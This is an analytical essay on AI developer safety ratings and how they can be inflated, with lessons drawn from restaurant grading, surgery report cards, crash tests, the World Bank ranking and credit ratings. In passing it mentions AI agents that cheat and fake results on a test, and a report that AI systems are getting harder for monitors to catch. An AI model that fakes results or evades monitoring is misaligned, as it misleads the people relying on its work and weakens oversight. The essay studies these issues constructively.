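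The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state just before the study period. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections fell across Southern California. They fell as much in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, as in Los Angeles.

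| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997, the last year before grading | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test, rerunning the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in foodborne admissions from mandatory grades was about 27% in Los Angeles and about 24% in the other southern counties, where grading policy had not changed.

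The original model also assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this reduced the estimated effect of mandatory grades from 27% to 18%. Adding campylobacter, the other leading cause of foodborne illness, reduced it to about 10%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the assumption corrected and Southern California as the comparison group, the estimate was zero, but the margin of error was roughly 20% either way, so the grades could still have had a modest benefit.

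Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion but agreed that the fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades' effect might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit Los Angeles' roughly 20,000 restaurants. Any effect should therefore have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles, but the decline was just as large in the rest of the region within the first quarter of 1998. They also point out that if the effect spread so easily, the original comparison with the rest of California would be invalid too.

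The outbreak better explains the result on illness. A follow-up study by Simon, Leslie and colleagues had found that grading reduced hospital admissions by 13.1%, but Ho and colleagues say that it has the same flaws. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so grades may well have sent customers to cleaner restaurants. Without the result on illness, though, it is again unclear whether scores rose because restaurants became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego.

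*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, supports the idea that customers react. It found that putting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to get a second warning. But the warnings depended on inspectors' scores, so this study doesn't show that fewer people fell ill either.

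The dispute over restaurant grades suggests that the effects of grading AI developers will be hard to measure, because there are only a handful of companies to compare. Even in Los Angeles, with thousands of restaurants, hospital records and a sudden change in policy, researchers took more than 15 years to discover that an outbreak could account for the main result.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

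In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards showing how many patients died after heart bypass operations. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk group, it falls to 2.0% with no improvement in skill. Raters try to prevent this by adjusting for how ill each patient was, but surgeons can notice warning signs that aren't in the records.

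Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared the two states with others that had no report cards. They used national data on elderly patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had it. The study therefore includes patients whom surgeons turned away, who are missing from the report cards.

Report cards did some good. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But surgeons and hospitals also selected their patients. On balance, Dranove and colleagues found that treatment used more resources and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sicker ones. They concluded that the report cards made patients worse off, "at least in the short run". The main limit on this result is that it may not hold over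 a longer period, when hospitals might improve and raters might get better at adjusting for risk. Only two states published report cards, so something else that happened in both could also have contributed.

The heart surgery report cards are a harder case for supporters of ratings than the restaurants, because they measured survival, which is what patients want from an operation. But the people being rated also decided which cases would count. AI developers similarly choose which models to release and which to use only inside the company, where raters can't test them.

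### The side of the car that nobody tested

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by insurers, added a new crash test to its ratings. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that thirteen carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test was introduced, and that almost three quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

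The carmakers had clearly responded, but they might have strengthened only the part that IIHS tested. To find out, IIHS engineers crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* gives the result for each model.

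| Passenger-side result | Models, all rated good on the driver's side |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

It is usually hard to measure whether companies improve only what a rating tests, because few tested features have such a close untested counterpart. Here, each driver's side could be compared with the untested passenger side of the same car, which held the maker and year constant. The gap between the two sides also mattered for safety. eDriving, a driver-training company, quotes the institute's lead researcher as saying that more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

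Seven SUVs are a small sample, however. The engineers also picked them for doing well on the driver's side, so any difference between the sides was bound to favour the driver. They had no passenger-side results for the same models before 2012, so we can't tell from the test whether passengers became less safe. Carmakers may have improved both sides but improved the driver's side more. The improvement for drivers was probably real in any case, because a car has to protect the dummy to get a good rating in a crash test.

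In response, the institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the first midsize cars it tested did quite well, with no poor or marginal structures, though their airbags and seat belts needed work. For 2018, the institute required a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its highest award. By April of that year, five of seven small SUVs in a new round had earned a good rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Only one of seven had done so in 2016, though the two rounds didn't test all the same models, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison.

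An AI rater could copy this method. If it publishes a benchmark of dangerous requests in English, it could also test each model on the same requests in a language it hasn't announced. A model that had become safer in general should do nearly as well on both. A large gap would suggest that the developer had trained it for the published version, although the model might always have been weaker in the second language. The rater would therefore need to track the gap over time, which the car engineers could not do.

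### A ranking that governments tried to climb

From 2003 to 2020 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a report on how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank began to rank countries a couple of years after the first edition. Much like the groups that rate AI developers, it had no authority to make those it rated change their rules or follow its advice.

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, used press coverage and data on regulation to show that governments changed their rules in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Some also reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do better in it. To test one possible reason, they ran an experiment in which professional investors judged investment opportunities, and found that the ranking influenced their judgements. The study also describes how several Indian ministries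 worked to improve the country's position. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

The experiment is good evidence that investors notice the ranking, but the evidence on governments is weaker. The Bank ranked almost every country, which left no obvious comparison group, and many governments were already cutting regulation for their own reasons. A government could also raise its rank without making things easier for most businesses. The Bank collected its data in each country's largest business city, or its two largest in the most populous countries, so a government could climb by simplifying the rules only in those cities. Doshi and colleagues mention doubts about the index's accuracy and about what countries had to give up to rank highly.

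An influential ranking also gives people a reason to interfere with it. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate irregularities in the data, reported that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's score in the 2018 edition, at a time when the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. China ranked 78th in that edition, which the Bank later corrected to 85th. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* says the investigators traced some of the pressure to the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim. They also named Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, who rejected the findings. For the 2020 edition, they found that senior staff had probably interfered with data on Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The day after the report came out, the World Bank (2021)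 announced that it was ending *Doing Business*.

The researchers who built the index were pressured to please China by leaders of their own organisation, who needed something from the country. A group that rates AI developers could face a similar conflict if those companies paid for its other projects, even if the rating team received none of the money.

### Where ratings worked, and how AI compares

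Ratings improved real performance most when they measured outcomes, when customers could act on them, and when improvement was cheap. No case fully met all three conditions, and AI developers meet them to varying degrees.

Outcomes matter because a company can change its paperwork more easily than its results. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that companies with more environmental "concerns" in KLD's ratings went on to pollute slightly more, but the "strengths" that KLD awarded for good environmental management did not accurately predict pollution. Many indicators in AI safety ratings resemble these strengths, because they give credit for having a framework, a policy or a named officer.

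Tests of released models are closer to crash tests, since they measure what the model does. But a crash-test institute can check its ratings against thousands of real accidents every year, and no such record exists for the worst harms that AI safety ratings are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. So raters can measure outcomes fairly well for everyday harms but must rely on tests and documents for the largest ones. The heart surgeons also show that measuring outcomes isn't enough if the rated party can choose which cases count.

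AI developers' customers can switch quite easily, because several companies sell similar models and a business can often move between them without rebuilding its product. It is much less clear that customers switch because of safety. A diner in Los Angeles sees a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window just before choosing where to eat, whereas someone choosing a chatbot would have to look up its developer's safety grade on another website. The San Francisco study suggests that this difference matters, because the same hygiene information had a larger effect when Yelp displayed it as a warning.

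Diners also have a personal reason to care, because they are the ones who fall ill. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, the victims are unlikely to be the customers who chose that model. Toxic emissions also mostly harm people who live near the factory rather than its customers. Polluters did respond to ratings, but mainly in heavily regulated industries, which suggests that managers worried about regulators as well as investors. For the most serious AI risks, a rating's effect may therefore depend less on customers than on whether developers expect regulators to act.

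The condition that AI developers meet most easily is having inexpensive ways to improve. Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with such options responded most strongly, and AI developers have many, such as answering a survey or publishing a policy. Pausing development would cost far more. Carmakers did make expensive changes, redesigning dozens of vehicles to pass a new test, but they could advertise a safety award to buyers whose own safety was at stake. For AI developers, the cheapest improvements are mostly changes to documents, where a better score is least likely to mean that the company is safer.

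Ratings may be most likely to change developers' behaviour when they measure something that harms customers directly. Gray Swan's test, for example, measures how often AI agents actually cheat. A business whose agent fakes results is itself harmed, so it has a reason to buy from a competitor. Improvement also seems achievable, since the cheating rate varies widely even between models from the same developer. If ratings can make AI developers compete on safety at all, the effect should appear in cheating rates before it appears in developers' plans for controlling superhuman AI.

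## Raising an AI safety score without raising safety

An AI developer can earn part of its safety score by signing a commitment or publishing a web page, whereas a carmaker's crash-test rating depends on how the car performs. How much of the score a developer can earn this way depends on what each indicator requires and whether anyone checks.

### What each indicator costs to satisfy

The table sorts examples from three ratings by what a company has to do, starting with what takes the least effort. The last column shows roughly how many of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index belong in each row. A few could go in either of two rows.

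| What the company has to do | Examples | FLI indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge | FLI: the EU's Code of Practice; the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit | 3 |
| Answer a questionnaire | FLI: its own survey; the G7 countries' questionnaire for AI developers | 2 |
| Publish a document | FLI: a whistleblowing policy; the standing instructions given to a model. SaferAI: a stated limit on acceptable risk. Stanford: a log of changes to the model | 11 |
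| Change how it works | FLI: outside testing before release; trials of how much a model helps people do harm. SaferAI: an executive in charge of risk | 15 |
| Achieve a result | FLI: scores on safety benchmarks; the company's record of serious incidents | 6 |

Sixteen of the 37 indicators require only a signature, some answers or a document. Another 15 require the company to work differently, but most of the evidence for those also comes from what companies publish.

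SaferAI relies on documents even when a criterion concerns how a company works. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk because its safety framework describes the role in detail. A company with an equally powerful risk officer would get nothing if its framework didn't mention the job. Stanford's index has less of this problem because it measures transparency, and a company that publishes more does become more transparent, provided that what it publishes is true.

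In its grading sheet, FLI gives no separate reason for rewarding companies that answer its survey, though the answers do fill gaps in the public evidence. FLI also scores whether companies have endorsed an open letter from October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. FLI reasons that an endorsement publicly commits the signatory to restraint, especially if it comes from the company's leaders. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of those companies' leaders had.

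FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a signature adds to a company's score. If every reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, each would add up to 0.4 points to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. With equal weights, its leaders could have raised the grade to a C+ by signing the letter, if their employees' signatures hadn't already earned any credit.

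Signing can have drawbacks for a developer, though. By signing, OpenAI's leaders would be calling for a ban on something they hope to build. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which it would have had little reason to do if signing had no drawbacks, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies use the code to show that they comply with EU law, so signing it brings obligations that regulators can follow up.

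A company can earn some of the credit intended for a safety framework by promising to write one. Of the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, Stelling and colleagues count twelve that did and six that didn't. Two of those six, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no published framework when FLI graded them in 2026. FLI says that companies without a framework gained a little in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

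### The gap between documents and conduct

Whistleblowing is the easiest area in which to compare a company's documents with its conduct, because FLI has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that did not match their policies. Even the best policies were weak on what happens after an employee makes a report, such as how the company investigates it.

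Reviewers saw a similar gap between what leaders say about AI risk and what their companies do about regulation. They considered Google "largely uncooperative on policy", although Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has publicly warned about AI risk. Elon Musk supported a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, but his company xAI has been silent on most other policy questions. FLI concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". These findings are informed judgements rather than audit results, because the reviewers worked mainly from company documents and press reports, and some of the whistleblowing cases are unproven allegations.

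SaferAI's method has another gap because it scores whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company could earn points for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would pass. It could also earn points for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

At least one company has clearly broken a promise in its framework. xAI committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, then released Grok 4 without the model card in which developers usually report them. A company can also do more than its written policies require. OpenAI told FLI that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, yet it has regularly published reports on malicious use of its models since 2024. But those reports mostly cover other people's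 misconduct, so they don't replace a duty for OpenAI to report its own failures.

None of these mismatches shows that a company wrote a document to please a rater, since companies also write policies for regulators, customers and their own staff. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation, but they don't identify a company that has done so.

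### When a published promise is worth rewarding

Documents still deserve some credit, because a published promise gives other people something to enforce. Stelling and colleagues could call Grok 4's missing model card a broken commitment only because xAI had made that commitment. Published pledges also let outsiders notice that four developers had weakened their promises to pause.

A framework can also help employees report problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told FLI that their whistleblowing policies cover violations of their published safety frameworks. An engineer who sees a manager skip a test can then report a breach of company policy, which is harder to dismiss than a personal opinion that the test mattered. In California a breach can also lead to a fine under SB 53, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

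This defence is weak because a company usually controls the wording of its promises and can change it. Enforcement may even encourage vaguer promises. The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 had a different problem. They were public, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor them. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what companies had done to keep them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making such a commitment, listing what they did for each part and what they would not have done otherwise. The second item matters most for judging a pledge because a company can easily promise what it already does.

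A rater could therefore ask whether an outsider could tell if the company broke the promise. If a company promises that "outside experts will test every new model before release", anyone can look for the experts' report on release day, but no behaviour would contradict "we value input from outside experts". Some promises include a way to check them, such as Meta's commitment to publish a description of how its models should behave, followed by test results showing how well they follow it. A rater could give a little credit for the description and much more once the results appear.

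### Choosing the best result on a public leaderboard

Testing a model directly avoids relying on what its developer says, but developers can influence test results too. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, the predecessor of the leaderboard that FLI uses to choose companies. It ranked models by general quality rather than safety. Visitors typed a request, compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. A statistical method then converted the votes into scores.

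*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the one for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard.

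Publishing only the best result lets a developer benefit from luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But if a developer can discard the lower score, the errors no longer cancel out. With margins of that size, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points above its true score on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points above.

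LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the size of this advantage. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. Both points make sense, since more votes make each score more precise. If a model's first 1,000 votes overstate its score by 20 points and 3,000 unbiased votes follow, the excess falls to about 5 points.

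Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage and got much larger figures, which deserve less weight. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. As LMArena points out, the result also depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose.

New votes remove the luck, but private testing still lets the developer learn which version voters like best, if the versions really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is true if the voters' preferences match what users need. To test what developers could learn from Arena's data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard,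 a test designed to resemble the leaderboard, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would climb the real leaderboard. It is still a good example of how training a model to raise its rating can work.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. They disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. LMArena says that any developer could do it and that its policy had been public since March 2024, while Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic groups. In response, LMArena promised to state the policy explicitly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's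 score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

This dispute shows that large developers test many versions on a public leaderboard and publish selectively, but not that they do the same on safety rankings, where first place probably brings less publicity and fewer customers. Still, a developer with 27 versions of a model could release the one with the best safety score even if the others were equally safe.

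### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety score can also rise without anyone trying to game it. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared common safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of chat models. Many of the safety scores closely tracked ability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, do no additional safety work, and report progress on safety.

Such a model might be safer in some respects. For instance, one that knows more may give fewer false answers. But the score wouldn't show that the developer had put more effort into safety, which is what a rating is supposed to encourage. A rater could correct for this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. If models at a certain level usually score 80 and one scores 85, only the extra 5 points suggest unusual care. *Safetywashing* cautions that a benchmark only weakly correlated with ability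 may still measure nothing useful.

The models in that study are now old, but newer work finds other problems with benchmark scores. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in more than 60,000 scored evaluations and ran a smaller experiment on how question format affects scores. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 percentage points higher when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list. On a benchmark for social bias, the difference was 4.8 points. Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement rather than to any change in the models' safety, because the questions were the same but the scoring methods differed.

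The software around a model also affects its safety score. One common design splits a task into pieces, gives each piece to a separate copy of the model, and combines the answers. This design lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, but on the sycophancy benchmark it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A ranking of the two models could therefore depend on which design the rater used. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88, so such a score is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

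These results affect FLI's grades, because four of its nine Current Harms indicators are results from public benchmarks. Developers that report their own results can choose the test format that makes their model look best, though Gringras doesn't show that any have done so. An outside group that runs the same test on every model at least prevents this. Monitoring models in real use could catch problems that benchmarks miss, but that may be getting harder too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

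### Raters who advise the companies they rate

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking. G42 scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one of them on the sentence that gives G42's rank.

G42 may have scored well because it took good advice, or because people from SaferAI helped choose the wording and SaferAI's criteria naturally reward the practices it recommends. The score is consistent with either explanation. Any favouritism did not get G42 a high score, since 24% is less than half of what a company could get by copying its rivals' best provisions. Readers can check SaferAI's published reasons for each score. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18% and would mainly move nine other companies up one place.

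Readers can discount a score after a disclosure, but they don't know by how much. SaferAI could solve this by having someone who didn't help write the framework score it again. If that person also gave G42 about 24%, the concern would largely disappear. FLI already separates the two roles to some extent by having outside reviewers assign the grades.

Both organisations also publish advice for every company they rate. This is less worrying than private help, since all the companies can use the advice and the public can see it. But it gives the rater a reason to be generous to companies that follow it. A higher score lets the rater tell its funders that the rating works, while an unchanged score may lead the company to conclude that following advice is pointless. A reviewer who doesn't know what the rater recommended would be under less pressure to reward companies for doing it.

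### Making scores harder to inflate

Keeping some questions secret works best for tests of models, because a developer that has really strengthened its safeguards should do well against attacks it has never seen. FAR.AI held back some of the attacks it could have used for its security ranking, which it calls "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Secrecy works less well for ratings of company policies. A company can't adopt a reporting procedure if it doesn't know the rater wants one, so the rating would lose its value as a guide to better practice.

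For policies, a rater could instead change some of the questions in each edition. This makes scores harder to compare over time, as happened when Stanford replaced or reworked most of its indicators. As a compromise, the rater could keep 30 questions to measure progress and replace ten to check whether companies are tailoring their policies to the questions they expect. Suppose most companies score 10 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, but one scores 30 points lower. The new questions may be harder, but that wouldn't explain why one company's score dropped so much more than the rest.

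Selective publication has a more direct remedy. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every result permanently and limit how many private versions each developer can test, perhaps to three at a time. A safety rater could also buy access as an ordinary customer, which would ensure that it tested the version people use. Companies can also be selective in FLI's survey, which lets them skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient. FLI publishes all the responses, so readers can see the gaps, but a reviewer has to decide whether a company left a question blank because its answer was bad or because its lawyers were too busy to review it.

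Outside testing has to happen early to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. Tests that finish this late may protect the public, but they can't prevent harm from employees' earlier use of the model. Testers also need to be independent. FLI notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their testers, which doesn't prove bias but gives testers who want another contract a reason to be lenient. FLI's latest survey asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to testers.

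Only an audit can properly check whether a company does what its documents promise. An auditor with access to test logs and meeting records could find out whether staff ran a promised test and whether anyone acted on the result. Such audits are rare. FLI found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and seven of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI assessed scored zero for internal audit. A new Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. Their value will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much access the auditors get. FLI's reviewers warn that such rules will achieve little if companies and regulators treat them as box-ticking.

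Without waiting for auditors, raters could publish separate grades for what companies promise and what they do. At present, a company with excellent policies and a poor record can get the same C as one whose policies and record are both mediocre. With separate grades, the first company might get an A for its policies and an F for its record, and another well-written policy would not raise the F.

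## Credit ratings written into rules and the resulting cliff effects

An AI developer that inflates its safety score gains little today beyond a better reputation. It would gain much more if a law or a purchasing rule depended on the score. Rules have depended on credit ratings since the 1930s, long enough for researchers to study how this affects raters, the companies they rate, and investors who have to act when a rating crosses a threshold.

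### From railway bonds to banking rules

Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade the risk that the borrower won't repay, on a scale of about twenty steps. In S&P's notation, AAA is the best grade and D means default. Bonds at BBB- or above are "investment grade". Bonds at BB+ or below are speculative, also called high-yield or junk bonds. Although BBB- and BB+ are adjacent grades, rules and contracts have made the step between them matter more than any other on the scale.

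John Moody sold the first ratings in 1909, in a book about railway bonds. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) traces how regulators came to rely on such grades. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises America's national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or above at the price they had paid, but made them write down anything rated lower. In 1936 the Comptroller banned banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating manuals to identify them. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Bankers protested that the ruling favoured big companies over sound ones, and that it would lull banks into trusting grades that described only the past. Agencies had previously rated bonds after companies sold them, but companies now wanted a rating before the sale.

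Many more rules followed from the 1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to name the agencies whose ratings counted. *Bond Ratings Matter* (Chen, Lookman and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2002 Senate count of at least 8 federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state rules that relied on these agencies' ratings. Some of the rules created cliffs, such as the ban from 1989 on savings and loan associations investing in junk bonds. Others made junk bonds more expensive to hold. An American life insurer had to keep more than three times as much capital in reserve against a BB bond as against a BBB bond (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, *Tiebreaker*, 2009). Many pension and mutual funds wrote similar limits into their own charters. Altogether, institutions that had to follow some rule about ratings owned more than half of all corporate bonds.

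### Selling access as well as information

Partnoy wanted to explain why credit rating agencies were thriving in the 1990s even though, on Partnoy's reading of the evidence, their ratings had become less informative. The usual explanation was reputation. Investors trust an agency that has been right before, so the agency must rate carefully to keep that trust. Partnoy argues that this changes once a rule depends on the rating, because the agency then also sells what Partnoy calls a "regulatory license", meaning the legal advantages that come with a good grade.

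Partnoy illustrates the argument with a company that certifies meat. While buyers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to grade accurately or lose its customers. Then the government requires all meat to carry a Grade A seal from an approved certifier. Sellers now need the seal whatever buyers think of it. As long as the certifier stays on the government's approved list, it can pass meat full of fat and filler, and if the list is short, it can also raise its prices.

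A credit rating can be valuable to a borrower both because it informs investors and because rules favour bonds with a good grade. The borrower will pay up to the combined value of the two. Suppose it is borrowing $500 million, and the rules alone make its interest rate 0.4 percentage points lower with an investment-grade rating. That saves it $2 million a year, so it would pay up to that amount for the grade even if every investor considered the rating meaningless.

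The timing fits this account. Ratings gained importance in the 1930s and again after the mid-1970s, when regulators were adding rules, but gained little in between. However, the rules of the 1930s followed a wave of defaults, which would have made investors want more advice anyway. In 1995, a senior Moody's executive also supported the account, telling regulators that their use of ratings had caused a "chronic sickness" in the business. This was more surprising because Moody's profited from those rules, although Partnoy suspects that the company feared closer regulation and expected to do well without the rules.

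If Partnoy is right, ratings should also have become less accurate after the SEC raised their legal value and limited competition in 1975. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard tested this with Moody's ratings from the 1970s and found that companies rated after the change were more likely to default or run into serious trouble than companies given the same grade before it. Economic conditions also differed between the two periods, so the change may not explain the whole difference.

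A safety label can keep its value without a rule behind it. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test appliances, and within about twenty years shoppers relied on its label although no regulation supported it. America's workplace safety regulator later named it one of two authorised testers for certain purposes, which gave it a licence of the kind Partnoy describes. The regulator then opened the work to any laboratory that met its conditions, and there were ten by 1993.

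### Ratings that no rule required

The main objection to Partnoy is that ratings also inform people. That claim is hard to test with modern data, because a downgrade can lower a bond's price through the rules even if investors learn nothing from it. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) avoid this problem by using Moody's 1909 book of ratings, which no rule or contract mentioned.

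The study compared bonds that got a worse grade than their prices had implied with bonds that got the same grade without such a surprise. After Moody's book of ratings came out, investors demanded 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points more interest on the bonds with bad surprises, an increase of about 3% to 5% on the average yield. Yields hardly changed for railways with leading investment bankers on their boards, perhaps because investors already trusted those companies. The gap between buying and selling prices, which tends to be wide when traders fear that the other side knows more than they do, also narrowed for bonds that Moody had rated.

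Moody based his grades mostly on public accounts, and Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce them from the same accounts. A letter grade seems to have been useful because few investors had the time or skill to work through a railway's books. The same could be true of AI safety ratings, which also condense long public documents that few customers read. But the study shows only that investors changed their minds, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that a rating can change minds and still be wrong. Moody also earned money from readers, whereas modern agencies mostly charge the companies they rate.

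Modern evidence is more ambiguous. Moody's once divided its broad grades into finer ones for all companies at the same time, though the companies' risk had not changed. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that bonds rose in value if the finer grade was better than expected, while the same companies' shares fell. Investors seem to have learned something about the debt's risk. Bernstein and colleagues object that rules already used ratings by then, so investors may also have cared how close a bond now was to a cutoff in those rules.

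In 2010 Moody's changed its scale for the bonds of American states and cities, which raised many grades even though the borrowers were no safer. *Credit ratings and the cost of municipal financing* concludes from investors' reactions that ratings still influence them apart from any rules. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* replies that Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and published the conversion method in advance. An investor who reacted only when the new grades appeared was probably responding to the label.

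Gillette, Samuels and Zhou (2021), in *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*, found that the cities with higher grades significantly reduced their disclosure. They may have felt less need to reassure investors once Moody's had done so. If AI developers behaved the same way, a generous safety grade could leave the public knowing less.

### Changing the rule while the information stays the same

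To measure the effect of a rule by itself, researchers need the rule to change while the ratings don't. This happened in February 2003, when the SEC gave official status to a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Investors could already read its ratings, but from then on they also counted under American rules.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, compared companies that DBRS had rated more favourably than the other agencies with companies it had not. After the SEC gave DBRS official status, a company's cost of borrowing fell by about 39 basis points for each step better its DBRS rating was. The effect came mainly from favourable ratings and was larger near the line between investment grade and junk, where the rules apply. If the cause had been that official status convinced investors DBRS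 was good at its job, its unfavourable ratings should also have raised borrowing costs, and its ratings should have mattered about equally along the whole scale.

Bongaerts and colleagues used a different feature of the rules. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every large American corporate bond, while companies choose whether to add a rating from Fitch. Under the most common rule, a bond with two ratings is classified by the lower one, and a bond with three by the middle one. The table applies this rule to a bond whose first two ratings fall on opposite sides of the line.

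| First two ratings | Fitch rating | Rating that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB- and BB+ | None | BB+ | Junk |
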